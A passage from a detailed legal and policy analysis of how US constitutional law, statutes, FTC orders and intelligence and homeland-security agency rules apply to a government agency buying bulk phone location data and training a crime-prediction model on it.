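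A flagged person is still about 89 times as likely to offend as the average owner. The Supreme Court has never set a percentage for the "fair probability" that probable cause requires, but one in 112 is clearly too low. For half of the flagged people to offend, the model could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000. The share would be higher for a more common offence. With 2,000 future offenders and the same error rates, about 15% of the flagged people would offend, which is still a weak basis for an arrest.

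A score also predicts conduct in the coming year without pointing to any past or ongoing crime. Officers could combine it with other evidence, such as a witness's description, and a court would consider everything together. The score might be a reasonable way to choose which of 20 existing suspects to investigate first, but it can't supply the other evidence. The EU prohibits certain crime predictions outright, but the US Constitution has no such rule, so American limits mostly depend on what officers do to the flagged person.

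### Pasco County

Officers need no suspicion to knock on a flagged person's door, watch the house from the street or look for minor violations of local rules. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, did this from 2013 to 2022 under a programme that listed people as "prolific offenders" and sent deputies to check on them at home.

The lawsuit that followed concerned the visits, and the court's order doesn't mention any purchased data. Wilson (2024), writing in *Case Closed* for the Institute for Justice, which represented the plaintiffs, describes the scoring system as a crude algorithm. Deputies looked for overgrown grass, missing house numbers and unvaccinated pets. One wrote in an email that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". They ticketed Tammy Heilman, whose son was on the list, for having chickens in her backyard, among other things. A separate system marked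 schoolchildren as at risk, and Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students* reports that getting one D in a semester or being the victim of a crime could be enough.

In *Taylor v. Nocco* (2024), about three months before the settlement, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the sheriff's written policies did not violate the Fourth Amendment on their face. Police may knock on a door for a legitimate purpose, as any visitor may, so whether these visits went too far depended on how often deputies came, at what hour and how they behaved. The judge left that question for trial, along with the parents' claim that deputies had interfered with their family relationships and the claim that the office should have told people they were on the list. He rejected the argument that the programme was so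 arbitrary that no procedure could have made it lawful.

The parties settled in December 2024 for $105,000. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) states that deputies' checks went beyond the ordinary visitor's permission to knock and interfered with family relationships, but also that the sheriff denies liability. It is more ambiguous than Wilson's account, which says the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution. The sheriff's office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision", according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*.

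The settlement bars the sheriff's office from returning to a substantially similar programme, and the court can enforce this. It sets no precedent for other police forces and leaves the office free to analyse data. In January 2023 the sheriff had already started a new list of "focused offenders", which uses no numerical scoring but still permits home checks.

Visits like these would also distort a model's training data. If deputies visit the 10,089 flagged people and charge them with minor offences, those people will have more charges than their neighbours. The charges would then make the first model's predictions look correct in the next model's training data.

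### Speech, discrimination and due process

The First Amendment protects association as well as speech. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from demanding the NAACP's membership list, because exposure would deter people from joining. A model that gave people higher scores for attending a mosque or a protest would raise a similar concern, and purchased location data shows attendance at both. But in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Court dismissed a challenge to Army files on civilian protesters, because the people suing could show only that the files made them uneasy. Someone the police had visited or put on a watchlist because of a score would have a much better case.

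Equal protection forbids the government to discriminate by race without an extremely strong justification. If the agency made race one of the 50 features, it would probably lose in court. A model that uses neighbourhoods and bus routes would be much harder to challenge, even if it flagged Black residents at three times the rate of white ones. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a plaintiff has had to prove that officials intended to discriminate, not just that the results were unequal. The Pasco order does not discuss equal protection. A commercial category such as "Asian Heritage", one of the types in the Experian product that Durham police used, would be easier to challenge than a postcode because its label refers to ethnicity.

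Due process requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, and a score alone may take away neither. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), Kentucky police put a man's photograph on a flyer of "active shoplifters" after his arrest, and a court later dismissed the charge. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation, without some further loss, didn't violate his right to due process. A phone owner would therefore need to show that the score led to something more, such as repeated home visits or the loss of a licence. In Pasco, the plaintiffs argued that being on the list amounted to probation without a conviction, and the judge thought the facts were too disputed to decide what notice the sheriff owed them.

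### Suppressing or deleting a model

If a court rules that the agency bought or searched the file illegally, a defendant can ask the judge to exclude the resulting evidence, including anything police found later because of it. But exclusion doesn't require the agency to destroy the model or stop using it on other people.

The defendant would also struggle to show that the training harmed him. If he wasn't in the original file, the training invaded only other people's privacy, and he can't assert their rights. If he was in it, the prosecution can answer that the model would have flagged him even without his row, since one row in a million barely changes the weights. He has a better argument against the score. The agency produced it from 90 days of his movements, so the illegal search led directly to his arrest.

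Prosecutors might argue that investigators later found the same evidence by lawful means. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), agents illegally entered a warehouse, saw bales of marijuana and then got a warrant without mentioning what they had seen. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence if the warrant was independent of the illegal entry, which it would not be if what the agents saw inside had prompted them to seek it. That condition would be hard to meet where police first noticed a defendant because of his score.

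The good-faith exception is likely to be the larger obstacle for defendants. The New York trial court ruled that agents had searched Hasbajrami's emails unconstitutionally but let prosecutors keep the evidence, because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in 2011, long before they could have been expected to know they needed a warrant. A court could likewise agree with the first defendants who challenge a model trained on purchased data and still admit the evidence against them.

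A civil suit can challenge the programme itself. The Pasco plaintiffs asked the court to prohibit future checks, and the sheriff argued that there was no longer anything to prohibit because he had ended the programme in 2022. The judge disagreed, since a sheriff can easily reverse his own policy. A court may reject the same argument from an agency that switches off its model when someone sues. But in reported decisions, no court appears to have ordered a US agency to delete a model because of a Fourth Amendment violation.

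The Federal Trade Commission has gone further with private companies. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage app company, to delete face-recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 it required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it reached a similar settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly identified shoppers as thieves. Its 2024 order against the location broker X-Mode covered both the company's location data and products derived from it, with exceptions such as consent.

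These orders treat the model as part of the company's gain from the wrongdoing, so the company can't keep it by deleting the raw data. The FTC doesn't have to show how much any one customer's data changed the weights. But the companies agreed to these terms in settlements, so the limits of the FTC's power remain largely untested in court.

The FTC can't order Customs and Border Protection or a police force to delete anything, because its consumer-protection powers cover businesses. If a vendor trained a model on wrongly obtained data and sold its scores, the FTC could order the vendor to destroy the model. Police who relied on that vendor would then get no new scores, but the order wouldn't erase the scores already in their files.

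## United States statutes that reach purchased data

Congress could settle the questions the Supreme Court has left open, but no federal statute generally prohibits agencies from buying people's location histories or training models on them. In an April briefing, EPIC (2026) concluded that federal privacy laws mostly do not restrict the commercial collection of personal data or its sale to agencies. The exceptions cover only certain industries or kinds of data, but several are relevant to the example purchase.

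### The Privacy Act of 1974

Congress passed the Privacy Act after Watergate and the exposure of the FBI's secret operations against political groups. The Act binds federal agencies but not Congress, the courts, or state and local governments, according to a primer from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026). A county sheriff could therefore make the example purchase without considering the Act. It also protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, which leaves out many of the people ICE is looking for.

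Most of the Act's duties apply only to a "system of records". Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines this as a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or by an "identifying particular assigned to the individual", such as a number. Coverage therefore depends on how the agency finds a record, whatever the record contains. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency must actually search by name, not just be able to. The Department of Justice acknowledges in its manual on the Act that critics have long complained that agencies can easily avoid it by not filing records under names.

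Every row of the example file carries an advertising identifier that Apple or Google assigned to a phone, so the agency could argue that it isn't a number assigned to an individual. It could cite *10 Ring Precision v. Jones* (2013), in which an appeals court held that the federal gun-tracing database is not a system of records because agents search it by the details of the firearm. The argument is weaker for a phone, which usually stays with the same person day and night, but no court appears to have ruled on advertising identifiers.

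Training doesn't retrieve anybody's record by name or number, because the program reads every row. The Army's inspector general cleared the Torch Concepts project on this ground. Searches by place or behaviour can fall outside the Privacy Act for the same reason. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026) describes how the Veterans Administration once searched by psychiatric diagnosis and age to produce lists of names for another agency. The report comes from the office of Congresswoman Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wants to rewrite the Act. It adds that the Act's definition of a "system of records" also fails to account for plain-language questions put to an AI system.

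The Privacy Act is more likely to apply when the agency labels the rows, because its staff must find the phones of the 2,000 people whom police charged. The judges in *Henke* thought that when an agency compiles information mainly to investigate people, "even a few retrievals" by name may be enough to create a system of records. The agency could argue that its software compared two lists in bulk and did not look anyone up. It could not make that argument about the finished scores if officers look them up by owner. The Act's detailed rules on computer matching cover only federal benefits and the federal payroll.

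If the file or the scores do form a system of records, the agency must publish a notice describing it. It may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose that a statute or executive order requires it to pursue. Since the Act defines "maintain" to include "use", this rule covers training as well as storage. Agencies meet it easily, because the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* explains that the information need only be relevant and necessary to one of the agency's legal purposes. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the Act also doesn't make agencies review their files regularly to see whether they still need them. The accuracy rule is more demanding, because an agency that makes decisions about people must keep its records accurate enough to be fair to them, and much purchased location data is inaccurate.

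An agency whose main function is enforcing criminal law can issue a rule exempting a system of records from the Privacy Act's relevance and accuracy requirements and from people's right to see and correct their records. It can also leave the sources of its records out of the public notice, so readers wouldn't learn that the data came from a broker. But this exemption covers files such as arrest histories and information compiled for a criminal investigation and tied to an identifiable person. A file on a million people, of whom the agency suspects a handful, fits that description badly. A second exemption, for "investigatory material compiled for law enforcement purposes", fits somewhat better, but it doesn't lift the accuracy requirement.

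**Religion, speech and protest.** Neither exemption lifts the ban on records that describe how someone exercises First Amendment rights. An agency may keep such a record only if a statute or the person authorises it, or if it is pertinent to an authorised law-enforcement activity. Courts have applied the ban to records outside any system of records. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that even collecting such a record can violate the ban. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), which concerned FBI files on the editors of Antiwar.com, the Ninth Circuit held that a record must be pertinent both when the agency collects it and for as long as the agency keeps it.

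This ban is probably the Act's strongest obstacle to the example purchase. Ninety days of movements show who went to a mosque, a union meeting or a protest, and the agency would have to explain how the attendance of nearly a million people it doesn't suspect of anything is pertinent to an investigation. It could reply that coordinates don't describe anyone's worship until somebody interprets them. It could also pay the broker to remove those places from the file before delivery, though the model would then lose some of its features.

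**Contractors.** An agency that hires a company to run a system of records for it must still apply the Act's requirements to that system. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that a contractor testing a passenger-screening programme for the TSA had collected more than 100 million commercial records without the public being told. The GAO concluded that people had not received the Act's full protection.

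Unlike that contractor, which was working for the TSA, some brokers build a database for their own customers and sell the government a subscription. CDT told Congress in 2008 that the Act's drafters clearly had not foreseen such companies. The same testimony describes ADVISE, a DHS data-mining system that linked several databases. Those databases were systems of records, but CDT thought the narrow definition of that term gave an incomplete picture of ADVISE's privacy risks. DHS suspended ADVISE after outside scrutiny.

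A person who sues for damages under the Privacy Act must usually show that the violation was intentional or wilful and that it caused harm. Successful plaintiffs are entitled to at least $1,000, but in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court held that a pilot could not recover for emotional distress after federal agencies shared records of his HIV status. Including someone's data in a training set will rarely cause them financial loss. An official who wilfully runs a system of records without publishing a notice commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000.

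### Privacy assessments under the E-Government Act

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment before they build or buy a computer system that handles identifiable information about the public. The assessment must explain what information the agency is collecting, why, how the agency will use it and with whom the agency will share it. An official other than the one buying the system must approve the assessment. National security systems are exempt, so the Act does little to restrain intelligence agencies' data purchases.

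Under the White House budget office's *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act* (Bolten, 2003), an agency must write a privacy impact assessment when it systematically adds a purchased database of identifiable information to its own systems. It doesn't need one to query a commercial source on an ad hoc basis.

The example purchase needs an assessment under this guidance even if the data contains no names. The agency plans to match phones to charge files, and information counts as identifiable if the agency intends to identify specific people by combining it with other data. Training might require a new assessment, because the guidance calls for one when a new technology significantly changes how an existing system manages identifiable information.

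An analyst who searches a vendor's platform is more likely to fall under the exception for ad hoc queries. In 2008 Congress considered a bill that would have required an assessment whenever an agency bought personal information from a broker. Karen Evans of the budget office objected that assessing brokers' own databases was "legally problematic" and could discourage brokers from helping agencies, according to Washington Technology's *Legislation to regulate data resellers raises concerns* (2008). GAO had recommended that the budget office clarify its guidance on commercial data, but GAO's *Government Use of Data from Information Resellers Could Include Better Protections* reports that the office had not done so.

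An agency can make even a highly intrusive purchase if it publishes an honest privacy impact assessment. If it skips the assessment, it risks a critical audit, like the one CBP, ICE and the Secret Service received in 2023, but probably not a court order. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the privacy group EPIC could not sue over a missing assessment for a presidential commission's collection of voter data. The court reasoned that the requirement protects the people whose data the government collects, and EPIC was not one of them.

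### Phone and internet companies

Congress has put tighter limits on phone and internet companies than on brokers. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a company that offers communication services to the public may not reveal the contents of customers' stored messages to anyone, with certain exceptions, according to the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010). It also may not voluntarily give other customer records, such as call logs, to any federal, state or local government body. But it may give them to anyone outside government, according to PolicyRisk's annotated text of the law, *Title 18, §2702*.

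Under the Stored Communications Act, a phone company can sell a broker customer records that it can't sell to the police, and the broker can resell them to the police. AT&T could not simply have sold its call records to drug investigators, and the Hemisphere programme used subpoenas, which the Act accepts for such records. But an internet provider may pass traffic records to a security firm, which may sell them to the Navy because the firm doesn't provide a communication service to the public.

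The app company in the example purchase doesn't need a broker to avoid the statute, because a weather app normally isn't a communication service. The judge in the JetBlue case reached the same conclusion about the airline's website. A dating app that carries messages between its users might qualify, but the statute would only bar it from selling directly to the government.

Section 222 of the Communications Act also partly closes the route through brokers for phone carriers' own customer records. It requires carriers to protect the privacy of customer information, whoever wants to buy it. AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint had sold access to customers' locations to aggregators, which resold it. *Location data*, a collection of posts by Bode, Cushing and Masnick on the blog Techdirt, recounts that stalkers, police and people pretending to be police got hold of the data. In 2024 the Federal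 Communications Commission (FCC) fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million.

The carriers paid and sued, arguing that only a jury could impose such fines. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1 (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. AT&T*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that an FCC fine doesn't bind anyone until the Justice Department sues to collect it and wins before a jury, which hears the case from the beginning. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, agreed about the jury right but would have refunded the money because the carriers had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

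The FCC can still fine carriers, but a carrier can now safely refuse to pay and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues within the five years it has to do so. If the fine were for selling commercial data, the department making that decision would include the FBI, which buys such data. Enforcing Section 222 would not help the million phone owners in the example purchase, because their coordinates came from apps, which the section doesn't cover.

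### Credit files and addresses

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 restricts sales to the government as well as to private buyers. It binds consumer reporting agencies, such as the credit bureaus, and the people who use their reports. A consumer report is a communication from such an agency that bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life, if the agency or its customer expects to use the information to decide on credit, insurance, employment or a similar matter. An agency may release a report only for the purposes the statute lists. These include lending and complying with a court order but not law enforcement in general, so police cannot buy someone's credit report out of curiosity.

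The Fair Credit Reporting Act has two large gaps. First, it lets a consumer reporting agency give any government agency a person's name, current and former addresses, and current and former places of work, and it lets investigators of international terrorism get the full report by certifying in writing that they need it. Second, the identifying details at the top of a credit file, which brokers sell as "credit header" data, have mostly fallen outside the definition of a consumer report because they don't bear on whether someone will repay a loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in December 2024 to bring this data under the statute but withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

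The agency in the example purchase needs address data to link phones to people. The location file itself almost certainly isn't a consumer report. Ninety days of movements show a lot about how someone lives, but the broker didn't collect them to help anyone decide on loans or jobs.

The purpose test produces an odd result for scores. If a vendor sold the woman's crime score to an employer deciding whether to hire her, the statute would probably apply, so she could dispute errors and the employer would have to tell her if the score counted against her. She would have none of these rights under the statute if the vendor sold the same score to a police force that then sent officers to her door.

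### Laws aimed at prediction

Congress has restricted prediction itself mainly through spending laws. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Total Information Awareness, a programme to search records of purchases, travel and communications for patterns that might reveal terrorists planning an attack. After a public outcry, Congress restricted the programme in February 2003. That September it prohibited spending on the programme, which had been renamed Terrorism Information Awareness.

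The ban named one programme and allowed related work on foreign-intelligence tools, as long as agencies used them abroad or only against non-US citizens. In 2006 the *National Journal* reported that parts of the research had continued under other names at an office linked to the NSA. The ban wouldn't affect an agency making the example purchase today, because the agency would be running a different programme with different funding.

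The bans on airline screening came closer to covering the example purchase. The TSA had planned a system, CAPPS II, that would check passengers against commercial databases and give each one a colour-coded risk rating. It replaced that plan in 2004 with Secure Flight, which compares names with government watch lists. In the 2005 homeland security budget, Congress prohibited spending "to develop or test algorithms assigning risk to passengers" who weren't on a watch list. The 2006 budget added a ban on spending for data obtained from, or still controlled by, anyone outside the federal government, except airlines' own reservation records. Congress repeated both bans in several later budgets.

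These two clauses are probably the closest federal law has come to banning the example purchase. One would have stopped the TSA from buying the file, and the other from training the model, even if no passenger ever received a score. But they applied only to airline screening, so ICE or the FBI could have built the same model in the same year with its own budget. A spending ban also generally lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

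The Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007 covers the whole federal government but only requires disclosure. Every agency that uses or develops data mining must describe it to Congress each year, including its data sources, how well it works and its effect on privacy. The Act defines data mining by three conditions:

- The agency, or someone acting for it, analyses databases to find a predictive pattern or anomaly that indicates terrorist or criminal activity.
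- The analysis is not based on a particular subject and doesn't use a specific person's details to retrieve information.
- Its purpose is not solely to detect fraud in government programmes or to protect government computers.

The Act covers data bought from a broker, since it excludes information that any member of the public can get without paying a fee, and brokers charge one. Training on the example purchase easily meets the first and third conditions, and it should meet the second while the program reads through the million rows. The agency's lawyers might object that labelling the data uses the details of 2,000 specific people. That would be a strained reading, because any model of this kind needs labels, so the definition would exclude most of the projects it seems meant to cover.

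Agencies have reported little under the Act. In 2004, before it passed, the GAO counted 199 federal data-mining projects, 54 of which used private-sector data, but its definition of data mining was much broader than the Act's. DHS has since published the fullest reports, on systems such as the one that assesses the risk posed by travellers and cargo. ODNI explained in 2008 that intelligence analysts usually start from a known or suspected terrorist and trace that person's connections, which the Act doesn't count as data mining. Agencies can also put classified details in a non-public annex. The Act sets no penalty for failing to report, and it doesn't apply to state or local police.

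### Orders against brokers

The FTC can act against brokers under its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. Its 2024 order against X-Mode requires the company to delete data and derived products, and forbids it to sell or share data on visits to sensitive places. The order against Gravy Analytics and Venntel, which became final in January 2025, has a similar ban. The sensitive places include family planning centres, mental health clinics and religious organisations, according to Resch. Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner, wrote that Venntel's data was "basically the same data" as the phone records in *Carpenter*, and in some ways more invasive.

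Both orders contain exceptions for the federal government. The X-Mode order doesn't cover data that the company collects outside the United States and that federal agencies use for national security. Gravy and Venntel may still supply sensitive location data to federal agencies for national security purposes, which their order defines broadly to include counterterrorism and sanctions enforcement. They may also supply it when federal law enforcement is responding to an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

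A model that predicts ordinary crime would not qualify for those exceptions. Venntel would have to remove visits to clinics and churches from the file before selling it, but it could keep the woman's 7.42 point because an ordinary home isn't on the list of sensitive places. Both companies must also check that their suppliers got people's consent. The order against Mobilewalla is stricter. It bars the company from selling data that reveals where someone lives, and from collecting data from advertising auctions except to take part in them. An agency that ran into any of these restrictions could buy from a broker the Commission has never pursued.

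### Sales to foreign adversaries

Congress and the Justice Department have been much stricter about foreign buyers. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from giving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or companies they control, access to Americans' sensitive personal data, including precise location.

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 also covers Cuba, Venezuela and sellers other than brokers. It bans selling precise location data on more than 1,000 American devices within a year, and the example purchase includes a thousand times that number. The rule applies even if the seller has removed names or encrypted the data, and it lists advertising identifiers among identifying details. The executive order behind the rule warned that foreign governments could use bulk data to develop AI systems and so exploit the data more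 effectively.

The rule exempts the US government's official business, so it doesn't restrict American agencies, but it weakens one of their arguments. ICE's lawyers have treated data tied to advertising identifiers as less private than phone-company records, while the Justice Department treats a file of the same kind of data as a national security risk if a Chinese company buys it. The government could defend this difference by arguing that a foreign power's intentions are worse, but not by arguing that the data is anonymous.

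The table sets these laws against the four stages of the example purchase. A dash means that the law does not restrict that stage.

| Law | Whom it binds | Acquisition | Retention | Training | Use of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | Federal agencies | Ban on recording First Amendment activity; notice if the agency retrieves by identifier | Relevance rule, with exemptions | Probably none unless staff look people up | Notice and accuracy, with exemptions |
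| E-Government Act | Federal agencies, except national security systems | Privacy assessment | Covered by the assessment | Possibly a new assessment | Covered by the assessment |
| Stored Communications Act | Phone and internet companies | Ban on voluntary disclosure to government, but not to brokers | – | – | – |
| Communications Act, section 222 | Phone carriers | Limits on sharing customers' locations | – | – | – |
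| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Credit bureaus and users of their reports | Limits on credit reports, but not on addresses | – | – | Only for decisions on credit, jobs and the like |
| 2003 ban on Terrorism Information Awareness | One Pentagon programme | No money | No money | No money | No money |
| Airline screening bans | TSA passenger screening | No money for outside data | – | No money for risk algorithms | Watch-list matching only |
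| Data Mining Reporting Act | Federal agencies | – | – | Annual report | Annual report |
| FTC orders | Named brokers | No sensitive places, with national security exceptions | Sellers must delete some data | – | – |
| Limits on foreign sales | Brokers and other sellers | – | – | – | – |

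## Agency rules and contract terms in the United States

Executive-branch officials, not Congress, wrote the federal rules that deal most directly with purchased data, which matters most when officials want to change them. A statute lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. An agency can usually repeal a formal regulation only after giving the public a chance to comment, but an internal directive lasts only until someone with authority signs another. For example, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued a directive on diversity and accessibility on 24 October 2024 and withdrew it in January 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives*.

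People outside government can rarely enforce a directive. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), tax agents had recorded a man without the approval their agency's manual required, and the Supreme Court let prosecutors use the recordings. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June on the use of AI in national security, ends with a standard clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. But agencies can discipline staff who break a directive, and auditors can hold an agency to it, as the inspector general did with Homeland Security's privacy policy in 2023.

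### The intelligence agencies' policy on commercial data

The main rule on buying data is a policy memorandum, ICPM 2024-504-01, which Avril Haines signed as director of national intelligence. It replaced a similar framework from May 2024, and ODNI amended it in February 2025. The amendment seems to have changed little. The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) reproduces the amended definitions, where the only substantive change is that "sex" replaces "gender identity" in a list of sensitive traits.

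ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* defines CAI as data of a type that companies customarily sell, lease or license to the public or to private buyers. The definition also includes data that a company supplies only for government use. It excludes data that an agency obtains through legal process.

CAI becomes "sensitive" if it meets two conditions. The agency must get it through a transaction that normally carries a fee, which includes a free trial. The data must also contain a substantial volume of identifying information about US persons (broadly, citizens and permanent residents), or more than a trivial volume of either of two narrower kinds:

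- data traceable to particular US persons about matters such as race, politics, religion, health or money
- data on activities that, over time, "establish a pattern of life", reveal affiliations or "facilitate prediction of future acts"

The example purchase qualifies on several grounds. One of the policy's examples of identifying information is a phone's movements over an extended period, if an analyst could combine them with other data to identify the owner. ICE's lawyers have taken the opposite view of advertising identifiers.

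Before buying sensitive commercially available information, an agency must assess whether the data supports an authorised mission, whether the agency has legal authority to buy it, and what the privacy and security risks are. It must make a reasonable effort to trace the original sources, judge the data's accuracy and bias, and consider whether filtered or anonymised data would work as well. It must also decide whether the value of the purchase "likely outweighs" the risks it can't reasonably reduce. It may reuse parts of another agency's assessment of the same data. The head of the agency, or a senior official with written authority, must then approve the purchase.

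Everyone who takes part in this process works for the government, and no step requires a judge's approval. An agency could probably satisfy most of the steps for the example purchase. Tracing the 7.42 point back through several suppliers to a weather app would be hard, but the agency only has to make a reasonable effort. The mission requirement is a more serious obstacle, since predicting ordinary crime isn't the job of most intelligence agencies.

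The policy also forbids agencies to use CAI to disadvantage people because of their race, sex or religion, or to act against someone "based solely on" the exercise of constitutional rights. A model that used mosque attendance as one of fifty features would probably not violate the second rule, because its score wouldn't depend solely on worship.

After the purchase, the agency must decide whether the data needs enhanced safeguards. The policy lists examples, such as limiting who has access, requiring written reasons for searches about known Americans, and requiring a senior official to approve data mining. But if the data does need enhanced safeguards, the agency only has to adopt "one or more" measures of this kind. So it could restrict access to ten data scientists and skip the approval for data mining.

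In an emergency, an agency may buy data first and do the assessment promptly afterwards. Small samples for evaluating a product are exempt, as are newspapers, books and public records. Each agency must report its sensitive purchases to ODNI every year, including their purpose, source and volume. ODNI must report to Congress annually and to the public every two years, and the first public report appeared in September 2026.

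The policy's largest gap is its limited coverage. It applies to the 18 intelligence agencies and offices, including the intelligence arms of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, but not to ICE or CBP. If a covered office buys data partly for its parent department's other work, it must follow the policy only "to the maximum extent practicable".

### Whether the policy covers training

The policy applies to "processing", which it defines to include "use". Training a model on a purchased file is a use of that file, so the policy covers training even though it never mentions models or weights.

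The policy covers training less thoroughly than it covers the purchase. Agency heads must approve "access" and "collection", but the policy doesn't require them to approve each new kind of processing. If an agency bought the location file to find smuggling routes and decided a year later to train a crime model on it, it would have to document the new purpose and include it in its periodic reviews, but the text does not clearly require a second approval. The finished model's 51 numbers don't identify anyone, so the rules on storage and deletion probably wouldn't apply to them.

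An exception for research could be even more useful to an agency that wants to train a model. Data bought for research and development is exempt from the rules on sensitive CAI if the agency notifies ODNI beforehand, a review board oversees the work, and the agency uses the data for nothing else without a full assessment. An agency could train an experimental model under this exception, delete the data, and later use the model to score real people, arguing that it was no longer using the data. The policy doesn't settle that argument, although scoring would require fresh location data, which would need its own assessment.

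ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the rule that explicitly addresses training. ODNI issued this intelligence directive on 17 January 2025 and amended it soon afterwards to remove references to diversity policy. It allows agencies to train or fine-tune AI only on synthetic data or on data they obtained and used in accordance with law and policy, and it names the commercial data policy as an example. An agency that skipped the assessment for the location file would therefore also break the training rule, though courts have not yet connected purchase and training in this way. The directive adds little if the purchase was proper, because training on properly bought data complies with it.

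ICD 505 also requires agencies to enter their models in a central registry and orders further guidance on models trained with commercial data or information about Americans. Congress has required the director to have AI policies of this general kind, including rules on documenting some training data, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*. A future director could rewrite the directive but not abolish it without replacing it.

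Its rules on risk are less secure because they depend on a 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-25, and a companion framework that barred, among other things, AI that tracks people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. In June 2026 NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a replacement that follows the civilian agencies' rules "to the extent appropriate". NSPM-11 itself forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this does not settle whether the example purchase is allowed, since the dispute is over whether it is unlawful. The privacy group EPIC dismisses such assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

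Nobody has publicly explained how much guidance the phrase "associated guidance" covers. In July 2026 the agencies' web page *AI Ethics* still listed both the companion framework and interim rules on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on vast collections of text and other data. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, has the text of the interim rules in *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024). Under these rules, buying a foundation model generally doesn't count as collecting its training data, unless the agency can recover that data, is authorised to do so and intends to. But if an analyst's prompt makes the model reveal something about a person that the agency didn't already hold, and the analyst saves it, the agency is presumed to have collected it.

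Under that reasoning, a broker could train the crime model on its own location data and sell the model to an intelligence agency, and the agency would not count as having collected data on anyone's movements. The collection rules would apply to the agency only if it extracted memorised records from the model.

### Defence and civilian agencies

Defence intelligence units also follow Defense Department Manual 5240.01 (2016). A unit may intentionally collect information about Americans only if it reasonably believes it needs the information for its mission and the information fits one of the manual's categories. One category is publicly available information, which the manual defines to include anything available to the public "by subscription or purchase", so much purchased data could qualify. But the manual requires closer review of unusually large or sensitive collections.

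The Space Force memorandum, dated 7 May 2026, is much more specific. It sorts commercial data into five levels, from data with no information about Americans to "Extremely Sensitive". Staff rate a dataset on its location data, sources and volume, among other factors, and the highest rating determines the safeguards. Precise, persistent location data on Americans is always in the top level. The example purchase, which covers exactly a million people, would not fit any volume category, because one is for fewer than a million people and the next is for more than a million. A colonel or civilian of equal grade must approve queries in advance, and each query must be "specific in nature".

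The memorandum's strictest safeguard calls for specific queries, such as its own example of an analyst looking up one address in Houston. Training a model on the file involves reading all 9 billion points, so it can hardly count as a specific query. If training isn't a query at all, the safeguard doesn't apply to it. The memorandum expires after a year at the latest.

The White House budget office's current AI rules for civilian agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, which does not cover national security systems. An AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Law-enforcement tools that assess the risk posed by individuals are presumed to be high-impact. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, keep people in charge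 of it and give those affected a way to appeal. U.S. Customs and Border Protection adopted its own procedures for deciding which systems are high-impact in 2025, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting* (2025).

Under M-25-21, the agency in the example purchase would have to do most of this work before using the scores, but not before buying the data. Proper testing would show that nearly everyone the model flagged for a rare offence was innocent. But the memorandum sets no minimum accuracy, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system, for example by finding that they would unacceptably impede critical operations.

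Homeland Security's written rules go further. Its AI directive bars improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals" and "predictions of emotional state or future behavior", according to Wilkinson's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). This is the only one of these rules that names the purpose of the example purchase, and it binds ICE and CBP. How much it prohibits depends on what counts as "improper". A revision that took effect in September 2026 also lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including this ban. Tom Bowman of CDT objects that the officer needs no independent review, doesn't have to tell Congress or the public, and can leave a waiver in place indefinitely. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expects any competent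 officer to find a justification.

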